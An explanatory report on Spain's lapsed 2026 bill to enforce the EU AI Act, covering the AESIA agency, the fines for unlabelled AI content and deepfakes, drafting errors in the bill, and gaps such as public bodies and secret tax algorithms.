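# Spain's AI governance bill, its fines for unlabelled AI content and the AESIA agency

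## What the law is for and how it reached Congress

Spain's AI governance bill was a government proposal to enforce the European Union's AI Act in Spain. The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies directly in every member state, but each must appoint supervisors and create a system of penalties. The Spanish government approved a first text, the 2025 draft, in March 2025. A revised version, the 2026 bill (number 121/000096), reached Congress, the lower house of parliament, in June 2026. The bill lapsed when parliament dissolved after Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez called an early election in October. The next government can reintroduce, rewrite or replace it, but Spain is still obliged to enforce the Act.

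### How the AI Act sorts uses of AI

The Act sets the duties for each AI system according to the harm its use could do. *Buen uso y gobernanza de la IA*, a set of slides on the 2026 bill from the prime minister's office (La Moncloa), shows this as a four-level pyramid. At the top are prohibited practices, such as social scoring, subliminal manipulation and emotion recognition at work. The slides give the example of a company that analyses its staff's faces, voices or gestures to decide who is "unmotivated" or "stressed", and then makes personnel decisions on that basis.

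High-risk systems are legal but carry heavy obligations. They include AI for recruitment, school admissions, courts and critical infrastructure, and AI used as a safety component in products such as lifts, toys or medical devices. One example on the slides is a screening algorithm that proposes job candidates from old hiring data and so penalises women. High-risk systems need risk management, human oversight, technical documentation and record-keeping, according to *El Gobierno da luz verde al anteproyecto de ley* (2025), the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's press release on the 2025 draft. Most of this work falls on the provider, who develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer, who uses a system under its own authority for anything beyond personal, non-professional activity, also has duties.

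Chatbots, AI-generated content and deepfakes (generated or manipulated images, audio or video that would falsely appear authentic) are at a lower risk level and carry a duty to inform the public. Spam filters and tools that summarise text are at the lowest level, and anyone may use them freely. The level depends on how a system is used, not on its underlying technique, so a text generator that is harmless in an office becomes a high-risk system when it drafts court judgments.

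The slides also list a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover beside the high-risk level, which is misleading as a guide to the 2026 bill. Under articles 15 and 30, that ceiling applies only to failing to report a serious incident. Most other breaches of the high-risk rules are in a lower grade, with a ceiling of €7.5 million or 1%.

The Union has since amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, known as the digital omnibus on AI. The regulation is meant to make the AI rules simpler to apply, and it also changes the Union's regulations on civil aviation and machinery. The slides link it to two new bans, one on realistic sexual deepfakes of identifiable people without their consent and one on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Spain proposed them with French support after Grok, the assistant on the social network X, produced nude images of women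 and minors, and the Union agreed to the bans on 7 May 2026. Article 14 of the Spanish bill, which classifies prohibited practices as very serious infringements, lists only the eight original prohibitions. On a plain reading, Congress would have had to amend the bill before anyone in Spain could be fined for breaking the two new bans.

### Why a directly applicable law needs a Spanish statute

The Act binds companies in Spain directly, but enforcement also depends on national rules. According to the August 2026 dossier on the *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* by the documentation department of the Congreso de los Diputados, the Act harmonises the maximum fines and the general principles, while each state chooses its authorities, organises inspections and sets the procedure for penalties. A state needs at least one notifying authority, which supervises the bodies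 that certify high-risk systems, and at least one market surveillance authority, which inspects systems in use or on sale and can order corrections or impose fines. The 2026 bill made AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisory agency in A Coruña, the main market surveillance authority outside the sectors that already have a product inspector. It gave smaller shares of the work to the data protection authority (AEPD), the governing council of the judiciary (CGPJ) and the financial supervisors.

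Fines must be based on a norm with the rank of law, which in Spain means an act of parliament or an emergency decree-law that Congress then validates, so an ordinary decree is not enough. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital, in *El Gobierno aprueba el proyecto de ley que garantizará una supervisión humana* (2026), cited Law 40/2015, a general statute on public administration, under which only such a norm can define infringements, penalties and the procedure for imposing them. The bill's preamble, in the Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026), gives the same justification for the bill.

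The AI Act's prohibitions took effect on 2 February 2025. That March, the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital announced that authorities could punish breaches from 2 August 2025 by applying the penalty rules in the draft. But a draft has no legal force, and parliament has not since passed those rules into law. A company in Spain that uses emotion recognition on its staff today therefore breaks a binding European prohibition, but by the ministry's own account of Law 40/2015, no Spanish authority can fine it under the Act.

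The company could still be penalised under data protection, consumer or employment law, which apply to the same conduct and carry their own penalties. A system that reads employees' faces will usually process personal data. The bill excluded general-purpose AI models, the large models that other products build on, from its penalties because the European Commission supervises them directly.

A lawyer could argue that a Spanish authority may already apply article 99 of the Act as it stands, because the article describes the main breaches and caps the fines, and EU law takes precedence over Spanish law. In the bill's preamble, however, the government treats the power to punish as something that only a law can confer. A court would have to settle the question, and could do so only if an authority tried to impose such a fine. If the government's reading is right, a later statute could punish only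 breaches that occur or continue after it takes effect, because the Spanish constitution bars administrative penalties for conduct that was not an infringement when it happened.

### From urgent draft to lapsed bill

The Council of Ministers approved the draft on 11 March 2025 under the urgent procedure, and the public hearing closed on 26 March. Citizens, companies, civil society bodies, academics and members of the judicial sector sent comments. According to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital, the bill's chapter on AI in the state's public sector came from the hearing rather than from the Act.

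The bill's sponsors had called it urgent in March 2025, but the government then took more than fourteen months to produce the final text, which the Council of Ministers approved on 26 May 2026. On 8 June the Bureau of Congress, which manages the chamber's business, referred the bill to the Economy, Trade and Digital Transformation Committee and gave members until 30 June to table amendments. The bill had less than four months in Congress, most of them in summer, so the delay came mostly before parliament received it.

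Sánchez announced the election on 5 October. Royal Decree 806/2026, published in the official gazette the next day, dissolved both chambers and set the vote for 29 November (Feito Iglesias, 2026, *Disolución de las Cortes*). Dissolution ends all pending legislation. Civio's *Estas son las leyes en tramitación que caen* (2026) counted 89 government bills and 220 other proposals under consideration at the time. The new parliament will debate them only if someone presents them again. Caballero (2026), in *Presupuestos, asilo o Estatuto Marco sanitario*, an article for the public broadcaster RTVE, listed AI regulation among the measures that would not pass. As of early December 2026, Spain has no AI enforcement statute and no pending bill to create one.

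Other member states were at different stages in August 2026, according to the dossier from the Congreso de los Diputados. Germany had already adopted its implementing law of 28 July 2026, which names the authorities, promotes test environments, sets penalties and already includes the changes from the digital omnibus. Italy passed a general AI law in September 2025 but delegated much of the adaptation to its government, whose draft decree went to parliament for an opinion in July 2026. Ireland named its authorities by regulation in July 2025, then introduced a bill in June 2026 to create an independent AI office and set penalties. France had put its provisions in a wide-ranging bill on adaptation to EU law, which the Senate had passed at first reading.

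Spain created an AI supervisory agency before any other European country, according to La Moncloa, and its draft came six months before Italy's law. In August, Spain was at the same stage as Ireland and France, with a bill in parliament, but it fell behind them when its parliament was dissolved.

### The majority a new bill would need

The 2026 bill was an organic law, the type that the Spanish constitution requires for fundamental rights, the electoral system and a few other matters. An organic law needs an absolute majority in Congress, or 176 of 350 votes, while an ordinary law needs only more votes in favour than against.

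The bill's fifth final provision gives organic status only to article 21.3, article 28 and the third final provision, and makes the rest ordinary law. Article 21.3 deals with police use of real-time remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition in a public square. It penalises, among other things, scanning without prior authorisation, exceeding the limits of an authorisation, and failing to delete the data after a refusal. Article 28 covers identification after the event, for example checking recorded footage against a suspect's face without requesting the authorisation that the Act requires. The third final provision amends the electoral law to make AESIA the supervisor of AI systems designed to influence votes, a task that the 2025 draft had assigned to the central electoral board.

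Because of these three provisions, the constitution requires an absolute majority in a final vote on the entire bill. The fines for unlabelled content and the powers of AESIA would therefore have needed 176 votes too, although they are ordinary law. A government short of support could avoid this by splitting the bill and passing the general penalties as an ordinary law, but that would delay the rules on police surveillance and elections.

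The new Congress may not need that device. Europa Press' *El PP gana las elecciones y suma mayoría absoluta con Vox* (2026) reported on election night that the conservative PP had won and could reach an absolute majority with Vox, the party to its right. EcoAvant's *Resultado de las elecciones del 29N 2026 en mapas y gráficos* (2026) gives 133 seats to the PP, 52 to Vox and one to the regional party UPN, for a total of 186. Sánchez's Socialists fell to 116. The PP cannot pass an organic law alone, but could with either Vox or the Socialists.

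### The government's case and its weak points

At the launch of the 2025 draft, Óscar López, the minister for digital transformation who presented both texts, said AI can help research into cancer and Alzheimer's, prevent natural disasters and discover medicines, or it can spread lies and hatred and "attack our democracy". This contrast is a fair reason to have rules, but a weaker reason for this bill, which would add someone to enforce rules that already exist in the Act. The better argument, made in the preamble, is that nobody can secure compliance with the obligations without a specific penalty regime.

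In May 2026, the minister made a second claim, that Spain is the best example that regulation and innovation do not compete. According to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital, he cited two EU-backed AI factories, a planned gigafactory, companies such as Multiverse Computing, and ALIA, a Spanish-language model built with public support. These examples show that Spain has an active AI sector, but not that enforcement is harmless to it, because Spain has never enforced the Act with fines. The regulatory sandbox, a supervised environment in which companies test systems against the rules before launch, could provide more relevant evidence. In December 2024, the government opened a call for up to twelve high-risk systems to take part for a year. If participants reach the market faster or with fewer legal doubts, that would support the minister's claim.

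In June 2026, ElHuffPost's *Así es la ley con la que el Gobierno quiere regular* (2026) reported that the bill worried the country's top data protection authority, who warned that society "must be vigilant". People who wanted less regulation were also concerned about the bill.

The parliamentary dossier raises the economic objection in more general terms, describing European policy as an attempt to avoid both a lack of control and excessive regulation that holds back competitiveness. Under the bill, a Spanish company might face excessive regulation where several authorities supervise its use of AI. A bank that used AI to select staff and score loan applicants, for example, would answer to AESIA for the recruitment tool and to the Bank of Spain for the credit model, with the AEPD still responsible for personal data in both. Under article 5.11, an authority whose decision could affect another's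 field must request a report from that authority, which has ten working days to reply. The government argues that specialised supervisors already know their sectors and that AESIA would act as a single point of contact. Whether this saves companies work would depend on how quickly the authorities agreed, which can't be known until a law is in force.

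## The duty to label AI content and the fine for breaking it

The transparency duties in Article 50 of the AI Act cover everyday uses of AI, so they apply to many companies that will never build or use a high-risk system. A shop with a chatbot or an advertising agency that uses a synthetic voice may have to comply. The 2026 bill would have let Spanish authorities fine companies that failed to comply, but the fines would have been much lower than the press reported in 2025.

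### What Article 50 requires

Under Article 50(1), providers must design systems that deal directly with people, such as customer-service chatbots, so that those people know they are dealing with a machine. Providers don't have to tell people this where it would be obvious to a reasonably attentive person. The European Commission's Q&A *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* recommends a narrow reading of this exception, which deprives people of transparency.

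Article 50(2) also requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect that it is AI-generated. The mark might be a watermark hidden in the pixels or a line of metadata, and a viewer may never notice it. According to the European Commission, source code and short sequences of numbers, symbols or letters need no mark. The Act also exempts tools that only assist with standard editing.

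Article 50(4) requires deployers, meaning anyone who uses AI professionally, to put a visible label on deepfakes they make, disclosing that the content is artificial. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a generated picture of a product in an advert is a deepfake if it could mislead buyers about the product's appearance or use, but a real product against a generated background is not, as long as the background doesn't mislead them about the product. In March 2025 the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital described the duty more broadly, as covering images of people who do not exist, but Article 2 of the 2026 bill adopts the Act's definition, under which a deepfake must resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events.

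The disclosure duty is lighter for art and satire. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 50 AI Act* still requires the makers of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work to disclose a deepfake, but in a way that does not spoil the work. A comedy programme could presumably put a notice in its opening credits instead of across a fake politician's face. Police and prosecutors need not disclose uses that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime.

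Deployers must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They can omit the label if the text has undergone human review or editorial control, provided that someone holds editorial responsibility for it. For example, a newspaper can publish an AI-drafted report on the city budget without a label once an editor has checked it, but a website that posts such reports automatically must label them. The exception covers only text, so if the newspaper illustrates its report with an AI-generated video of the mayor, it must label the video even if an editor has checked it.

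Article 50(3) separately requires deployers of emotion recognition and biometric categorisation systems to inform the people exposed to them. Article 50(5) requires all of this information to be clear and to reach people by their first interaction with the system or first exposure to the content.

### When the duties began and how to comply

These duties took effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the digital omnibus on AI, delayed one of them for some providers. Those with systems on the market before that date had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty in Article 50(2), while providers of newer systems got no extension. The regulation did not postpone the duty to disclose deepfakes, so the whole of Article 50 has applied since 2 December. FEDIL, an industry federation in Luxembourg, advises that content published before the start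 date does not need to be labelled retroactively.

The new ban on realistic sexual deepfakes made without consent also took effect on 2 December, and it applies even if they are labelled.

The European Commission has issued two documents to help companies comply. The first is a voluntary code, which it announced on 10 June in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the code generally calls for providers to use several layers of machine-readable marking and for deployers to label deepfakes and certain texts. Several layers are useful because a single mark is easy to lose. For example, a screenshot discards a file's metadata. However, the European Union noted in the omnibus that codes of this kind carry no presumption of conformity, so a supervisor could still find that a signatory had broken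 the Act.

The second document, the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), appeared on 20 July, less than two weeks before the duties began. In a communication that day, the European Commission (2026) said that formal adoption would wait for the translations. A Spanish version is now available. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* describes the guidelines as non-binding but meant to shape national enforcement. They would have carried some weight in Spain, because article 8.2 of the 2026 bill required supervisors to take the Commission's guidelines especially into account. Following them would have given a company a good but not guaranteed defence.

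### The €35 million figure and the actual bands

In its release of 11 March 2025, Spain's Ministerio para la Transformación Digital listed the failure to label a deepfake as a serious infringement, the middle of the three Spanish grades, with fines of €500,000 to €7.5 million, or 1% to 2% of turnover. Press reports that month wrongly put the fine for unlabelled AI content at up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, which is the ceiling the ministry gave for prohibited practices. The order of the release may have contributed to the mistake, since the largest fines come first and labelling appears further down without an amount of its own.

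For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the misreported 7% would be €140 million. The ministry's 2% would be €40 million.

The 2026 bill still classed labelling failures as serious but changed the fines. The table compares the fines that the ministry announced for the 2025 draft with those in article 30 of the bill. All percentages are of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year.

| Infringement | 2025 draft | 2026 bill |
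|---|---|---|
| Very serious: prohibited practices | €7.5 million to €35 million, or 2% to 7% | Up to €35 million or 7% |
| Very serious: other | €7.5 million to €15 million, or 2% to 3% | Up to €15 million or 3% |
| Serious, including labelling failures | €500,000 to €7.5 million, or 1% to 2% | Up to €7.5 million or 1% |
| Minor | No amount in the ministry's release | Up to €500,000 or 0.5% |

The bill removed every minimum fine in the 2025 draft and halved the top percentage for serious infringements. The firm with a €2 billion turnover would have faced a fine of €20 million to €40 million under the draft's percentages, but would face at most €20 million under the bill. A supervisor could fine a small publisher a few hundred euros for one unlabelled image, whereas the draft's fixed range started at €500,000.

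The government also softened its position on companies that ignore a supervisor. In 2025 the ministry listed disobeying a supervisor's orders as a very serious infringement, but Article 16 of the bill classes failure to carry out a supervisor's measures as serious, the same grade as failure to label AI content.

### What a company could pay

For most larger companies, article 30 caps the fine at €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the cap when turnover is above €750 million. No Spanish authority can apply these figures until parliament passes a law, but they show what the government intended.

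If the firm in the earlier example, with a turnover of €2 billion, published an advertising campaign with an unlabelled deepfake of a well-known actor, its maximum fine would be 1% of that turnover, or €20 million. Under article 40, it could take 25% off the proposed fine by admitting responsibility and another 25% by paying before the final decision. Both reductions apply to the original amount, so together they would cut a €20 million fine to €10 million. In return, the firm must give up any administrative appeal, and if it later goes to court, it must pay back the discount.

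A company that published a hundred unlabelled videos in a coordinated campaign would probably face one fine rather than a hundred, because Spain's general law on administrative penalties treats repeated breaches under a single plan as one continuing infringement. If the company did not correct the breach after the decision, article 30 would allow the supervisor to impose periodic penalties, each up to 10% of the fine, or €2 million on a fine of €20 million. The supervisor would have to give the company at least a month to comply before each penalty.

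Under article 30.8, a supervisor may cap a small firm's fine at the lower of the two figures instead of the higher. For a firm with a turnover of €4 million, that cap would be 1% of turnover, or €40,000, and both reductions would bring it down to €20,000.

The word "may" (*podrá* in the Spanish) is a weakness in the drafting. The amended text of the Act, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, makes the lower figure the ceiling for every small or medium-sized firm and gives the supervisor no choice. If a Spanish authority read article 30.8 as optional, it might claim the power to fine the same firm up to €7.5 million. That claim would probably fail, because article 30.7 ties all fines to the limits in Article 99 of the Act. For this breach those limits are €15 million or 3% of turnover, so the firm's ceiling under EU law would be 3%, or €120,000. The doubtful wording therefore exposes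 the firm to another €80,000 at most.

The problem is bigger for small mid-caps, companies that are too large to count as small or medium-sized but have fewer than 750 staff and meet certain financial limits. In July 2026 the European Union extended the lower-figure rule to them, but the Spanish bill predates that change and has no such rule. A regional media group with 400 staff and a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €7.5 million under article 30.1, although the Act now allows no more than €3 million.

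| Company | Ceiling in the 2026 bill | After both reductions | Ceiling in the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm, €4 million turnover | €40,000, using the lower figure | €20,000 | €120,000 |
| Small mid-cap, €100 million turnover | €7.5 million | €3.75 million | €3 million |
| Large firm, €2 billion turnover | €20 million | €10 million | €60 million |

The media group should win a challenge to a fine above €3 million, because the Act takes precedence and article 30.7 of the bill refers to the Act's limits. But the group would have to know about the conflict and contest the fine. A new bill could remove the problem by copying the mid-cap rule.

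### Whether the fines are too heavy or too light

Some of these provisions support the argument that the fines are too heavy for small firms and the media, and others support the argument that they are too light. This report bases both arguments on its own reading of the bill, not on the statements of named critics.

The argument that the fines are too heavy depends less on the amounts than on how the bill classifies the offence. Article 38 lets a company avoid a fine by correcting its conduct and accepting a formal warning, but only for minor infringements. A labelling failure is always classed as serious, so a local newspaper that forgot to label one synthetic photograph would not be entitled to this option. Proceedings for serious infringements can last eighteen months. The discount for early payment could also push a small publisher to admit a breach it had good grounds to dispute, for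 instance by arguing that a cartoonish image would not fool anyone.

The bill does offer some protection. Under article 9.4, a supervisor could close a complaint if the company had already corrected the problem. Under article 31, it would have to weigh the number of people affected, the harm done, the company's size, its cooperation and whether it acted deliberately. Because there is no minimum fine, a small newspaper should pay little for an honest mistake. But these decisions are left to the supervisor, so a publisher deciding whether to run a satirical deepfake cannot know in advance how lenient the supervisor will be.

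The opposite case starts from Article 99(4) of the Act. According to the law firm CMS, breaches of the Article 50 duties carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. Spain would set the maximum at €7.5 million or 1%. A retailer with a turnover of €2 billion that earned an extra €15 million from a misleading deepfake campaign could be fined the maximum, take both reductions and still keep €5 million. Under Article 31, profits can raise a fine, but not above the maximum. Consumer law could add a further penalty, so the retailer might not profit overall.

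This criticism has less force for the largest AI developers, because Spain would not fine them. Under the omnibus, the Commission's AI Office has exclusive power over most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and over systems built into very large online platforms. It can fine their providers up to the full €15 million or 3%. A developer that failed to mark the output of its own image generator would face that ceiling, while a Spanish company that licensed the same model for a design app would face the lower national one. The Spanish ceiling would matter most for large deployers, such as retailers, advertisers and broadcasters that use other companies' tools.

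In the preamble to the bill, published by the Congreso de los Diputados, the government argues that the grades and the criteria for setting fines make penalties both dissuasive and proportionate to the gravity of the conduct. It adds that the maximums follow the thresholds in Article 99, which is only loosely true. The figures of €7.5 million and 1% appear in the Act, but as the ceiling for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The government applied them to labelling without explaining why 1% would deter a large company when the Union had chosen 3%.

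For large deployers, the argument that the fines are too light is the better one. The argument that they are too heavy is strongest for mid-caps, whose maximum fine is higher under the bill than under the Act. Experience could change this assessment. If large companies kept publishing unlabelled deepfakes after paying fines, the ceiling would be too low, and if small publishers gave up lawful satire or illustrations, the rules would be too harsh or too vague.

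### Whether Spain may set a lower ceiling

Article 99 does not expressly forbid a lower national maximum. It requires member states to set penalties that are effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and it sets fines of "up to" certain amounts. A government can read "up to" as an outer limit, within which it may grade infringements as its own legal tradition requires.

The other reading is that the Union fixed the maximum so that the same breach would expose a company to the same range of fines in every member state. Under Article 99(4), a company in breach "shall be" subject to fines of up to €15 million or 3%, which suggests that every national authority should have that full range. On this view, Spain can fine a particular company less but cannot rule out the higher amounts in advance. The text supports either reading, though this one fits better with a law meant to harmonise the market.

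The Court of Justice of the European Union would make the final ruling. The Commission, which member states must notify of their penalty rules, could bring a case against Spain, or a Spanish court could refer the question during an appeal. Even if Spain lost, a company already fined under the lower ceiling would probably not have to pay more, since the law at the time of the breach would not have allowed a heavier penalty. The next parliament could avoid the dispute by adopting the Act's figures for labelling.

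### The wrong paragraph in article 17

The bill also contains a drafting error that could help providers escape the fine for unmarked content. Article 17.1.b makes it a serious infringement to breach "article 50, paragraphs 1 and 5" of the Act, and describes the breach as failing to mark synthetic audio, images, video or text. But the marking duty is in paragraph 2. Paragraph 1 is about telling people they are dealing with a machine, which article 17.1.a already covers with the same citation. The drafters probably copied the citation from there.

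This slip matters because the rule is penal, and Spanish law requires the legislator to define each infringement precisely and forbids authorities to extend the definition by analogy. A provider that released an image generator without any marking could argue that it had complied with paragraphs 1 and 5, and that no Spanish law punished a breach of paragraph 2. The supervisor would reply that article 17.1.b describes the marking duty in plain words, so no provider could have misunderstood it. That reply is persuasive, and a court might well accept it, but correcting one number would settle the point without litigation.

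The error does not affect the fine for unlabelled deepfakes, because article 21.1.b correctly cites Article 50(4). Whoever drafts the next bill can correct the mistaken reference before it does any harm.

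## Who and what the penalties leave out

The bill would not have covered most people who make deepfakes. The labelling duty applies to deployers, and the EU AI Act does not count people who use AI in a personal, non-professional activity as deployers. A teenager who fakes a video of a teacher therefore doesn't have to label it, but an advertising agency that publishes the same video does. The bill also exempted public bodies from fines, left general-purpose models to the European Commission and let the tax authorities keep their algorithms secret.

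### Private people who post deepfakes

In the preamble to the bill published by the Congreso de los Diputados, the government describes the Act's infringements as market offences, separate from the existing laws that people may break by misusing AI. Some of those laws reach further than the Act on deepfakes. Data protection law exempts purely personal or household activity, but the Court of Justice of the European Union held in Lindqvist (2003) that the exemption does not cover publishing personal data on an open website. The AEPD can therefore fine a private person who posts a deepfake of someone identifiable, even if it is labelled. The victim can also sue for damages under a 1982 organic law on honour, privacy and image.

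Criminal law covers the worst cases. In June 2024 a juvenile court in Badajoz gave fifteen minors a year's probation for spreading AI-generated nude images of girls in the town of Almendralejo. It convicted them of offences involving child sexual abuse images and offences against moral integrity. The law is less certain for adult victims, because the offence of sharing intimate images without consent was designed for real recordings.

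The government had tried to close that gap. Its bill on protecting minors online, as presented in 2025, would have criminalised spreading realistic sexual deepfakes of anyone without consent. elDiario.es' *Decenas de leyes en el aire por el adelanto electoral* (2026) lists the protection of minors on social media among the measures that lapsed in October. In January 2026 the government approved a draft reform of the 1982 law to cover AI imitations of a person's image or voice. No bill on image rights is now pending, because the dissolution of parliament ended all pending bills.

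The remaining gap is deepfakes that don't involve anyone's image or personal data. A realistic fake video of a dam bursting counts as a deepfake under the Act, which covers places and events, but a private individual who posts one doesn't have to label it. Spanish criminal law punishes false alarms that set off an emergency response, so a video that only frightened a town might go unpunished.

### The new ban on sexual deepfake systems

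The EU's new ban on AI systems that produce sexual deepfakes is a better answer to cases like Almendralejo than a labelling duty. According to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's description of the May agreement, the ban covers putting such systems on the market as well as using them. A supervisor could pursue the company behind an app even if the app's users were private individuals whom the Act does not cover.

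Article 14 of Spain's bill stops at letter h) of the Act's Article 5(1), the last of the original prohibitions, so it omits the new ones. Members of Congress could have proposed adding them, but their deadline for amendments fell eight days before the Union adopted the final text, and any amendments lapsed with the bill.

Under article 5.9, AESIA would supervise compliance with any new ban until the Council of Ministers chose an authority. AESIA could therefore have ordered a company to withdraw an app that undresses people in photographs, and fined it for disobeying, but not for offering the app.

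The simplest fix is to add the new prohibitions to the list in article 14. A general reference to Article 5 "as amended" would also cover later bans, but a company might object that Spain's legislature had not defined the offence.

### General-purpose models

Leaving general-purpose models to the Commission has practical advantages. One model can be used in thousands of products across the Union, and few national authorities have the expertise to examine it. National supervisors could also reach conflicting conclusions about the same model.

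The bill is inconsistent about general-purpose AI models. Article 3.1.a applies the law to providers of AI systems "and of general-purpose AI models", but the preamble excludes every infringement that EU law reserves for the Commission to supervise, and gives these models as its example. A Spanish preamble helps courts interpret a law but does not bind them, so a supervisor might try to rely on the article.

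Articles 14 to 29 contain no infringement for the duties specific to model providers, and a Spanish authority cannot create one, so it would have nothing to punish. The drafters may have mentioned these providers in article 3 because article 6 gives AESIA a small role in coordinating the opinions that Spain sends to the European AI Board on alerts about the providers' models. Deleting the mention would remove the doubt without changing who can be fined.

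Central supervision limits what Spanish authorities can do. If one found that a model's safeguards worked badly in Catalan or Basque, it would have to persuade the Commission to act. It could still pursue a Spanish company that built a faulty product on another developer's model.

### Public bodies that break the rules

Article 39 covers public-sector entities, from ministries to town councils, as well as constitutional bodies and their regional equivalents. If one of them broke the Act, the supervisor would declare the infringement, issue a warning and order the body to stop the conduct or correct its effects, but could not impose a fine. Article 99(8) of the Act allows this exemption by letting each member state decide how far to fine its own public authorities.

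The preamble offers little justification for not fining public bodies, except that the Act allows it. The usual argument is that such a fine only moves money from one public account to another, and that patients or pupils bear the loss instead of the official responsible. Spanish data protection law takes the same approach.

In its proposed amendments, *Enmiendas al Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso* (2026), the Spanish association of tax advisers, AEDAF, argued that the bill placed a full regime of duties and penalties on private companies while granting the administration opacity and immunity. It called this difference in treatment unacceptable. The August dossier from the Congreso de los Diputados lends this some support, explaining that the Act sets stricter duties for certain public uses of AI because they can directly affect citizens' rights.

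The stronger objection, based on the bill's text, is that the exemption also weakens corrective orders. When a company ignores an order, the supervisor can impose periodic penalties of up to 10% of the original fine. A public body has no original fine, so its periodic penalty would be zero. Ignoring the supervisor's measures can be a new infringement under article 16, but a public body would only receive another warning.

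The supervisor can seek disciplinary action against individual officials only by referring the matter to the body's personnel authorities. If the body ignored earlier orders or reports, article 39.4 requires the supervisor to record this in its decision and lets it tighten the corrective measures, but does not hold anyone personally responsible. Data protection law is tougher. If senior officials disregard technical advice, the decision must include a reprimand that names the post responsible, and the official gazette publishes it. The next bill could copy that rule and keep the exemption from fines.

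Article 39 also does not define "public sector". Spain's general statute on public administration includes state-owned companies in the term. Under that definition, the public broadcaster RTVE would get a warning for an unlabelled deepfake, while a private channel could be fined millions of euros. A competitor could argue that Article 99(8) refers to "public authorities and bodies", which need not include a company that competes for viewers. A definition limited to bodies that exercise public authority would avoid the dispute.

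### Police use of live facial recognition

The Act forbids police to identify people in public places with live facial recognition, except for a few purposes such as finding a kidnapping victim, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime. The bill classifies use outside these exceptions as a very serious infringement in article 14 but as a serious one in article 21.3.a. Under article 33.3, when one act constitutes two infringements, the supervisor applies the penalty for the graver one, so article 14 would prevail.

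A police force would not be fined for either a serious or a very serious infringement. The classification would mainly affect the time limit, which is five years for very serious infringements and three for serious ones. The supervisor also could not fine the company that sold the cameras for breaking this ban, because the Act prohibits police from using live identification, not companies from selling it. The seller would still have to meet the rules for high-risk systems.

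The rest of article 21.3 is more useful because it makes breaches of procedural safeguards separate infringements. For example, police who start scanning in an emergency must request authorisation within 24 hours. But the bill does not name the court or authority that would grant it. The Act allows police to use the exceptions only if their member state first sets detailed rules in national law on requesting, issuing and supervising authorisations, and the bill contains none. Unless another Spanish law supplies these rules, police cannot lawfully use live identification even to look for a kidnapped child.

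The bill treats searches of recorded footage more leniently. Article 28 classes a failure to request the required authorisation as a minor infringement, with a time limit of one year for penalties. A person whose face police have run through a database may not find out within that time. Because the infringement is minor, a supervisor might also close the case with an unpublished warning under article 38. If that option is open to police forces, the public might never learn about an unlawful search. Classing the failure as serious would extend the time limit to three years and rule out the unpublished warning.

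### The inventory of state AI systems

The bill excludes fines for state bodies. The chapter on these bodies, which the ministry added after the public hearing, relies on transparency instead. Article 12 creates an inventory of AI systems used in the state's electronic administrative procedures, whether or not they are high-risk. Each state body must also appoint an AI officer, a permanent employee with technical and legal knowledge who advises on matters such as discriminatory bias and a system's effect on fundamental rights. According to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital, the officer would also advise on projects and public procurement.

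The inventory could have helped citizens discover that a ministry was using AI on their applications. But Article 12 only requires each entry to identify the provider, the deployer, any other company involved in supplying the system, and the system's category. It does not require a description of what the system decides or how often it is wrong. A later decree would have set the inventory's format and named the body in charge.

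The chapter does not apply to regional or local government, because the national government wanted to respect their constitutional power to organise themselves. But the regions run most schools and hospitals, so the list would have left out many of the public systems that affect people's daily lives.

The exceptions remove more, covering defence, national security, critical infrastructure, systems still under development and anything directly or indirectly related to cybersecurity. Systems that detect fraud in benefits or contributions are also exempt, as are those whose details fall under the limits in Spain's transparency law. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a fraudster who knows which signals trigger an inspection can avoid them. But a claimant wrongly flagged by a fraud system has a strong interest in knowing that the system exists, and an entry with its name and category would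 reveal little to a fraudster.

AEDAF also criticised the restriction to administrative procedures. It argued that the tax agency could claim that a program for selecting taxpayers for inspection works before any procedure begins or merely supports staff, and so leave it out. AEDAF's amendment would have added systems used for preliminary inquiries and risk selection, and any system that significantly influenced an official's decision. The amendment is sound because a score that determines whom the agency investigates can matter as much as the final decision.

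The bill also has no penalty for omitting a system from the inventory. The infringements in articles 14 to 29 concern duties under the AI Act, but only Spanish law requires the inventory. A ministry that ignored this duty would not even receive the warning provided for in article 39.

### Secret tax algorithms

The bill's first final provision would have amended the general tax law to keep information about automated and AI systems used against tax fraud confidential if disclosing it could weaken tax enforcement or help people evade tax. The authorities could not have revealed that information to the public, taxpayers or "bodies outside the application of taxes", though they could still have described the systems in general terms.

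AEDAF feared that the last phrase could shut out the courts, the AEPD and AESIA. Citing the government's own impact report, it also objected that the government had added the clause after the consultations, so no advisory body had assessed it. AEDAF nevertheless quoted several of those bodies in support. The CGPJ had warned that people struggle to challenge the results of opaque algorithms in court, and the state's legal service had recommended rules that gave tax AI a legal basis, guarantees and limits. If AEDAF is right about the timing, these comments concern the general problem rather than the clause itself.

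The fear about the courts is probably exaggerated. The constitution guarantees judicial review of the administration, and the data protection and AI supervisors get their inspection powers from EU law, which takes precedence over a Spanish tax statute. The restriction on taxpayers is more serious because the clause states it explicitly. EU data protection law gives individuals a right to an explanation of some automated decisions, but a company that the system selected for inspection could not rely on that right.

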